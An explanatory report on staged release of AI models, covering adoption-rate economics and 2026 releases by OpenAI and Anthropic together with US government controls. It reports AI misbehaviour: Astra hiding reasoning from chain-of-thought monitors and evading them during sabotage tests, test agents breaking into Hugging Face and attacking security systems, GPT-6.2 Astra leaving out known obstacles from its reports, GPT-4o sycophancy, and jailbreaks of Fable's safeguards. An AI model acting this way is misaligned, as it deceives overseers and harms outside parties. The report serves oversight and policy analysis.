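OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o went better for the company, though not for everyone. It first spent months making newer models warmer and giving users more control over their tone. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but in a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could still mean several hundred thousand people. Fortune (2026) described a small group who begged Altman to keep it available. In May OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

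The two cases concern the same model but support opposite conclusions. OpenAI had admitted, in a post that Willison quoted, that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Users' attachment to the model may therefore have been partly a harm of the deployment, and it also made the deployment harder to end. Alder should likewise expect its most dependent customers to object most strongly to a withdrawal, even if they are the ones that most need it.

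### What waiting is worth

How fast Alder should go depends on how likely a withdrawal is to fail, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that full use of the agent produces a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. The agent has a 0.2 probability of proving harmful, in which case it causes a loss of 10 in period two wherever Alder cannot withdraw it. In period one, Alder runs a pilot of size *s*, a share of full use between 0 and 1. Any pilot above some small minimum size reveals by the end of the period whether the agent is harmful. If it is, Alder tries to withdraw it, and the attempt fails with probability *q*.

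The value of the plan has three parts:

- The pilot earns *s* in period one.
- With probability 0.8 the agent is safe, and full use in period two earns 1, which adds 0.8.
- With probability 0.2 it is harmful. The withdrawal fails with probability *q* and then costs 10*s*, which takes off 0.2 × *q* × 10*s* = 2*qs*.

The plan is worth 0.8 + *s*(1 − 2*q*) in total. If *q* is below 0.5, a larger pilot increases this value. If *q* is above 0.5, a larger pilot reduces it, so Alder should run the smallest pilot from which it can still learn what it needs to know.

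| Chance that withdrawal fails | Pilot with 5% of full use | Full release in period one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.2 |

Now suppose Alder gets the information without any deployment, perhaps from a conclusive laboratory test during period one. It can then wait with *s* = 0, a plan worth 0.8 whatever *q* is. If *q* is 0.7, waiting beats the small pilot by 0.02 and full release by 0.4. If *q* is 0.3, Alder should still release fully at once, because use is profitable in the meantime and Alder can probably withdraw the agent.

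In the row for 0.7, full release is worth 0.4, so a company that compared it only with never releasing the agent would go ahead. But waiting for the answer is worth 0.8, twice as much. An irreversible step removes the chance to act on later information, so it can make sense to postpone even a project that looks profitable today. Economists call the value of keeping that chance open *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, set out the idea in 1974.

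The threshold equals 1 divided by the product of the harm's probability and severity, so it varies from case to case. Here it is 1/(0.2 × 10), or 0.5. If the severity were 100, Alder should favour the smallest useful pilot whenever the chance of a failed withdrawal exceeds 5%.

Two of the example's simplifications make large pilots look better than they should. The first is keeping *q* the same however many people use the agent, although dependence tends to grow with use. If *q* equals *s*, the value becomes 0.8 + *s*(1 − 2*s*), which peaks at 0.925 when the pilot covers a quarter of full use. The second is placing all the harm in period two, although GPT-4o's flattery affected people before OpenAI could act. If a harmful agent also caused a loss of 5 in period one, the expected loss would cancel that period's earnings, and a larger pilot would never be better.

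### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, every sector starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses, such as cyberattacks or disinformation. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time. Some sectors using the technology can then return to the old one, but others are stuck with it. The damage in a stuck sector is proportional to how good the technology has become, because they reason that a more capable tool is more dangerous when misused.

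People learn whether a disaster is coming only by waiting to see if one happens. Let μ be the current probability that a disaster is coming and λ the rate at which it would arrive. As long as no disaster happens, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology.

If the technology suits all sectors equally well, as in the paper's numerical example, a sector should adopt when

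*Q*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > μλη × [*Q*<sub>O</sub>/(ρ − *g*<sub>O</sub>) + (*d* − 1)*Q*<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − *g*<sub>N</sub>)]

*Q*<sub>N</sub> and *Q*<sub>O</sub> are the outputs of the new and old technologies, and *g*<sub>N</sub> and *g*<sub>O</sub> are their growth rates. ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, η is the chance of being stuck, and *d* is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. The left side is the extra output from adopting today. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes now and traps the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

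Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage and speeding up as confidence grows. When potential damages are large, faster improvement eventually becomes a reason for slower adoption, because the damages would grow faster too and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. When damages are small compared with output, faster improvement is a reason for faster adoption.

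In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of disaster, which would arrive after an average of 20 years if it came at all. They also assume that half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

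Those figures depend too heavily on the model's assumptions to serve as a timetable for AI. The model assumes slow learning, so 20 years without a disaster lower the chance of one only from 20% to about 8%. It also assumes that the two technologies are equally good at the start, so early adopters gain almost nothing. In the 2.6% growth case, the formula implies that no sector should adopt the new technology for about the first 18 years. A technology that was already much better than the old one, or whose dangers came to light within months, would spread sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman call for caution about their conclusions and stress how uncertain the parameters are.

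### Learning by using

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning and gets a different answer. His model has two periods and a single planner. Each unit of use brings a benefit *b* and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. The planner therefore learns only through adoption, and full adoption is certain to reveal whether AI is harmful.

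Suppose first that the planner can reverse adoption completely. Full adoption is then worth

*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*

where δ is the weight on the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of period one. The last is the benefit of carrying on in period two if AI has proved safe. Take *b* = 1, *d* = 5 and δ = 0.9, and let the planner put the chance of harm at 30%. Period one has an expected loss of 0.5, but the knowledge is worth 0.63, so the planner should adopt AI everywhere in order to find out. This holds up to a 32% chance of harm. Without any prospect of learning, the planner should refuse above 20%.

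If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning pushes planners towards the middle. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 15% would adopt AI fully if there were nothing to learn, but should now begin with about 73% and wait for news. One who puts it at 22% would have refused, and should now try it in about 44% of the economy. (Gans's manuscript of January 2024 contains slips of algebra in its printed thresholds, so these figures come from its payoff formulas.)

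Gans calls the other assumption "lab learning", since Acemoglu and Lensman let society discover the danger without using the technology. He compares the two by asking how the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period:

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for pessimists |
| From laboratory work or time | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

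An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the damage before learning anything.

The papers therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, an optimist should slow down if the step is irreversible. They differ on speed mainly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn while they wait, whereas for Gans a pause can leave people knowing no more than before. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also list learning from early adoption as an important subject for later work, along with the possibility that early adoption increases the risk.

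Which assumption fits depends on the harm. Alder's security-testing firms can find out in a sealed environment whether the agent writes attack code, so deploying it to millions of people would add danger and teach little. Gans thinks laboratory learning works well when a product behaves much the same inside and outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials often do. He trusts it less when people change their behaviour in response to AI. Students might lose motivation because chatbots make assessment unreliable, or they might learn more from personal tutoring, and a test on a few of them would not settle which effect is larger. A small test also would not reveal the danger of a subtle flaw that becomes dangerous only when half the world's software contains it.

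OpenAI's sycophantic update fits both accounts. Use exposed the problem within two days, but a sycophancy test before release might have exposed it with less harm. The case also shows a weakness in Gans's model. In the model, wider adoption always makes people more likely to discover a harm, but users in OpenAI's A/B test rated the harmful version favorably.

Outside the model, Gans (2024) accepts in a newspaper column, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, that the consequences of AI are likely to be hard to reverse, and recommends more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

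### Setting the pace

Alder doesn't need to release all of its agent's powers at the same pace. Suggestions that a programmer reviews are easy to withdraw and do little lasting damage, so Alder can offer them widely and learn from the results. If the agent can send payments or publish code that thousands of other programs use, a failed withdrawal is far more likely to do serious damage. Alder should test those powers as much as possible without real customers, and then with very few. It can also speed up the release by reducing *q*, for instance by keeping backups, delaying irreversible actions, and having customers practise working without the agent.

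A company left to itself will tend to go too fast, since it bears only part of the harm. Suppose Alder would lose 2 from a harmful agent and everyone else together would lose 8. The plan is then worth 0.8 + *s*(1 − 0.4*q*) to Alder, so full release is its best choice at every value of *q*. Even if withdrawal is impossible, Alder expects to gain 1.4 from full release, while society as a whole expects to lose 0.2.

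Acemoglu and Lensman reach the same conclusion in their larger model, and add that companies may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform might profit from AI-generated disinformation that seriously harms democracy. A tax on use can correct both mistakes if the government sets a separate rate for each sector. A uniform tax slows adoption but cannot change the order. They suggest that a "regulatory sandbox" could change it by letting companies in sectors with little potential for harm choose freely, while keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. Regulators would need some idea of the potential damage in each sector, which Acemoglu and Lensman think is a reasonable assumption. In a separate working paper, Gans favours making companies liable for harm after the event, and finds that this works better than advance restrictions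 in many situations. Liability can make a company count other people's losses as its own, but it helps less if the harm is more than the company can pay for.

The pace should differ most for open weights, because they cannot be withdrawn once published (*q* = 1). In the two-period example, if Alder publishes the agent's weights straight away, the release is worth −0.2 to society. If Alder instead hosts the agent for everyone in period one, with a 30% chance that withdrawal would fail, the release is worth 1.2, and Alder can still publish the weights in period two if the agent has proved safe.

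## How have AI developers staged their own releases?

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages in 2019, each with a larger model. It published the weights of the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

Each stage lasted about three months. OpenAI spent part of the third stage working with four research institutions, which could also study the unreleased full model. In August OpenAI announced that it planned to publish that model within a few months. It said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan, but did not say how serious a finding would have to be.

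Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07. OpenAI treated the small increase from the August version as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning is risky because a developer that compares each version only with the one before can approve a series of small steps without ever judging the total increase. A team at the Middlebury Institute also showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI still published the full model's weights, although its own detector caught about 95% of the model's text and the company had estimated in August that a useful detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

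OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code written for that purpose and no actual cases. It also conceded that it could not know of every threat. People ran GPT-2 on their own machines, where OpenAI had no logs, so nine months without a known case is weak evidence that there were none.

Other developers had also caught up. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November some had released larger models, so the last delay probably gave very little protection. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

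### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Seven years later, Anthropic put much tighter limits on a hosted model. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was concerned that Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model, would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. On 7 April 2026 it therefore gave the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to pay for their use. Willison, an independent developer, agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) because he thought the software industry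 needed time to prepare.

The first stage lasted eight weeks. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the roughly 50 original partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. It said it would admit about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, once each had met its security requirements. Many of the new organisations worked in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as water, power and healthcare.

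Anthropic learned from the first stage that the slow part of security work had moved from finding flaws to verifying them, reporting them to the software's maintainers, and getting them fixed. Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support towards those later tasks.

The figure of 10,000 is harder to interpret. The partners included some of the world's best security teams, they were searching unusually hard, and Anthropic was helping to pay. They would have found some of the flaws with older tools. Anthropic also announced how many flaws the partners had found but not how many they had fixed, which is the number that matters to the software's users.

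Anthropic said it would release a model of this kind to the public only with safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of its cyber abilities. As far as it knew, no developer had built such safeguards yet, and it named no test for whether they were robust enough. It also had limited time, because it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI issued a warning about a model that may have been comparable.

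### Internal use as the first stage

That model was Astra, and at the time only OpenAI's staff could use it. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

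- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and develop working attacks on them.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets.

OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

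It had good reason to include testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Bloomberg (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents in which test versions of their technology reached outside platforms. A trial can therefore harm people who never agreed to take part, even if the system has no outside users. Alder's rule that its agent must work without internet access in stage 1 could prevent such harm if the agent can't get around the restriction.

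After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It delayed a large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, until 28 August. It paused training of its most capable systems again in the autumn, and according to Bloomberg it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. Removing internet access makes the first stage safer but less realistic, since most customers will eventually use the model online.

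OpenAI now requires an evaluation before internal use as well. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, describes this "blocking" evaluation, which tests *alignment*, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its programming tool. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as they did for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

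A comparison of this size, based on real work, is better evidence than most developers have at a gate. But the monitors rely partly on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to sabotage a task, it sometimes escaped the monitors. The drop in flags could mean that Astra misbehaves less, hides misbehaviour better, or both. OpenAI leans towards the first explanation because Astra also broke fewer rules in other alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes alignment tests by two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

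OpenAI widened internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to Astra, in steps. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before letting more staff use the model in Codex, OpenAI tested how it behaved, improved the isolation of the company's research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the model's system card, the blogger thezvi gives OpenAI some credit for its monitoring and alignment checks but doubts they would be enough when it mattered most.

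### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. It argued in *Path to Astra* (2026) that new safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. On 3 September it gave the model to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get access "in the coming days", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

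A few days is long enough to catch crashes, as Microsoft's employee rings showed, but OpenAI could hardly have learned much about misuse or harms that develop slowly before the next group got access.

OpenAI was more cautious about what Astra may do than about who may use it. According to a statement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, the public version would review code for security and help to patch it but refuse to write a *proof-of-concept exploit*, a working attack that demonstrates a flaw. A small group of testers would get the advanced functions first, followed by more defenders.

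Most of the evidence for this decision came from tests that compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set, OpenAI asked for forbidden help with cyberattacks using *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. Another test, which drew on the Hugging Face incident, gave the models a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the runs, and Astra never did.

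These are large improvements, but about one jailbreak in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, and a patient attacker can make many attempts. OpenAI relies on further layers, including classifiers that look for misuse and monitors that stop suspicious tasks. It warned customers that these would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

A developer can also expand what a system can do after everyone has access. On 29 September OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card covering "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A monitor that was adequate when a person gave Astra one task at a time may not be adequate for an agent that runs continuously, so a change like this should have its own gate.

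In late September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg, the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Holding back a finished model costs a company money and gives its competitors time, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI's gate can stop a release.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans got it on the first day, with no preview for selected organisations. It was better than GPT-6 Astra at attacking software. Infobae reports that in a test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, V8, the new model ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore tightened the default restrictions, and admitted that this made the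 new model less useful than the old one even for permitted security work. OpenAI reserves a version with fewer refusals for a smaller, separately approved group, according to the system card as quoted by thezvi.

The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. This resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. The new version may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, or OpenAI may have decided that the fault was tolerable. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI did not publish the passing score.

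### Vetted defenders and their complaint

The smaller group belongs to the upper tier of Daybreak. OpenAI had split the programme into two tiers on 10 August. Axios's *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models were then refusing requests from many defenders. At that time, Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber restrictions. Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model that could also check whether an attack worked. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio called the split "a good first step" in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

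On 5 November OpenAI offered a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Red customers. The Vanguard USA, relaying reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, describes extra identity checks, closer monitoring, and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour. OpenAI had already used the model to find at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. CyberScoop wrote that the model had also developed attacks for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, but TechCrunch wrote that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 *potential* issues there, at a cost of $1.2 million. CyberScoop's version would be a far more impressive result, because a working attack proves that a flaw exists, while a potential issue may turn out to be harmless.

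Anthropic offers one model as two products with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos* on the unofficial guide mythos.one. Fable 5.1, on general sale since 1 September, either declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to one of Anthropic's Opus models. Mythos 5.1 relaxes those safeguards for vetted organisations. The US government had ordered the suspension of all access to an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 to the public, and PYMNTS reported that it topped one widely cited index of model ability.

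When a company sells one model in two versions, only refusals and filters keep the public from using the abilities the company considers too dangerous for them. Millions of people may already be using that model, so a successful jailbreak immediately undoes part of the staging. But the company can tighten a filter for everyone within hours, and the public gets the rest of the model without waiting.

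Some security researchers object that the restrictions favour attackers. They say even members of Daybreak Blue are at a disadvantage against criminals who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. Those criminals don't have to apply for access or explain why they want an exploit. OpenAI made a similar argument when the US government was controlling access to GPT-5.6, complaining that the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others.

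The developers reply that vetting lets them give defenders a head start. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to get its best models to trusted defenders before attackers use AI at scale. It admitted that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and promised to adjust them. Anthropic points out that attack and defence rely on the same skill, which makes it hard to build a safeguard that is both strong and precise.

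Both sides have a point, but the defenders' complaint is partly overstated. They can run the same open models as the criminals, so a refusal from Astra usually denies them an extra advantage and leaves them with tools similar to the criminals'. That advantage may still matter a great deal, because an attacker needs only one serious flaw that the defender hasn't fixed. The complaint is strongest for people who have no vetted access. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, but Project Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion.

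### Gates and comparison groups

The developers were fairly open about who got each system first. They were much less specific about what would have made them stop.

| Release | First outside users | Time before wider access | Condition for going further | Comparison reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Anyone, starting with the smallest version | About three months per size | Partners' findings or misuse could change the plan | Credibility of text from different sizes |
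| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Eight weeks to the first expansion | For general release, safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse | None in the announcement of the expansion |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected Daybreak organisations | Days | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests and a simulation |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Subscribers to paid ChatGPT plans | None | Safeguards under the same framework | GPT-6 Astra, in tests |
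| GPT-6 Cyber | Some Daybreak Red customers | Restricted since 5 November | OpenAI's approval of each customer | Earlier OpenAI models, in its own tests |

OpenAI comes closest to publishing its conditions for release in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, first issued in December 2023, defines Critical specifically enough that an outside expert could argue about whether a model meets the definition. But the definition only determines when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI still decides whether those safeguards are good enough, and Astra's 91.5% refusal rate would be easier to judge if the company had said beforehand what rate it required.

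None of the companies' accounts describes a controlled trial. The companies compare one model with another, which can show that Astra follows rules better than Sol in a test, but not whether releasing Astra made the world's software safer. That also depends on what attackers and defenders do with Astra.

When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, it could have tested whether joining helps organisations fix flaws faster. It had to check the security of about 150 organisations before admitting them, so some would presumably have to wait. Anthropic could have admitted them in random order and compared how quickly those admitted and those still waiting fixed the flaws that people reported to them. Break-ins would be a poor measure, since serious ones are probably too rare to show a difference among 150 organisations in a few months.

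Anthropic could have admitted the most critical organisations first, so that a water company, for example, wouldn't have to wait because it lost a draw. It could then have drawn lots among the rest, who would have had to queue in some order anyway. A harder problem is that when a member of Glasswing fixes a widely used program, the organisations still waiting get the repair too, so the trial would underestimate how much the model helps.

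## What happened when the US government began to control releases?

Until the summer of 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves when a model was ready for the public. The government tested some models before release, but only with the companies' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the US Commerce Department, does this testing. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

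On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had had similar agreements since 2024 and had renegotiated them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which let testers see what a model could do if its filters failed. The new agreements also provide for tests in classified settings and after release, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

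CAISI could tell a developer what it had found, but the developer still decided what to do about it. CAISI's position was also weak. It had no permanent basis in law, and in April it had lost a new director after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his past ties to Anthropic.

### Could the president require testing?

The day before CAISI's announcement, news reports said the administration was considering a mandatory review of new models. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that the president probably had no legal power to impose one. They looked mainly at the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden had used in 2023 to require AI testing. Title I of the act lets a president give defence contracts priority. Title III provides loan guarantees and grants for critical goods. Title VII lets the government gather information from companies,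 for example by inspecting their books to find weak points in a supply chain. Ball and Frazier thought that forcing a company to hand over a model did not fit neatly under any of these titles. They dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934 more briefly, expecting courts to reject such a stretched reading.

Ball and Frazier instead proposed a voluntary test period of two or three weeks at CAISI. If CAISI found a serious danger, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others protect themselves. Companies would have reason to agree, because none would want to be blamed if hackers used its untested model to disrupt an election. They also thought a voluntary scheme was the best way to avoid a compulsory one.

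### The executive order of 2 June

The White House planned to sign an order on AI security in late May and invited the heads of AI companies to the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that the White House cancelled the signing after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, who reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of the US lead over China.

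He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process with four steps:

1. Officials develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and set a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify.
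2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The May draft had allowed up to 90 days. Thirty days is enough to run a set of benchmarks, but not to repeat the eight-week biology trial by Hong and colleagues. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before release to the public. The order therefore provides for early access for the government and then a preview for partners, but it sets no minimum length for the preview and no condition for ending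 it. It also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify on that ground.

Outsiders may never learn where the threshold lies. Secrecy has a reasonable purpose, since developers could train their models to do well, or badly, on a published test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats two companies alike. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts this secrecy with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria are public. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that an intelligence agency makes the decision rather than a civilian one.

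The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Senator Bernie Sanders complained that a voluntary scheme did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that it would stay voluntary, and evidence to support his doubt emerged ten days later.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

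On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private testers helped it spend thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

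At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The suspension illustrates why O'Brien and colleagues had recommended that developers prepare measures between full access and shutdown. The government wanted to exclude one group of users, but Anthropic could not separate that group from the rest. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers to consider whether they need controls to identify their foreign users.

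The letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reporting that researchers at Amazon, a major backer of Anthropic, had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Cybersecurity News (2026) attributes the concerns behind the directive to Amazon executives and NSA reviewers.

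Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models did not also pose. He said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to the AP report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

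The government may have worried more about future jailbreaks than about this one. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the report convinced officials that jailbreaks giving users dangerous cyber abilities were imminent. That was a serious possibility, because only safeguards kept Fable's users from the abilities of Mythos. But this jailbreak yielded routine security work, which is poor evidence that someone was about to unlock Mythos's dangerous abilities.

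Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic still had to agree with the government on when its other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, could use Mythos 5 again.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The wording suggests that this includes the old safeguards, in which case the government's own testers did not consider them weak even before the repair.

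Axios noted in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that it remained unclear what had satisfied the Commerce Department, particularly about foreign nationals. A better classifier does not identify them. Anthropic did promise the government more cooperation, including earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to help with its tests, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, said in CyberScoop that he welcomed the models' return but saw in the affair "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

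### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers. Sam Altman had planned to open it to everyone and called the change "bad news". OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

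OpenAI limited the release at the government's request, but accounts differ slightly on how much control officials had. Axios and the AP wrote that the government approved the customers, whereas OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, but acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools.

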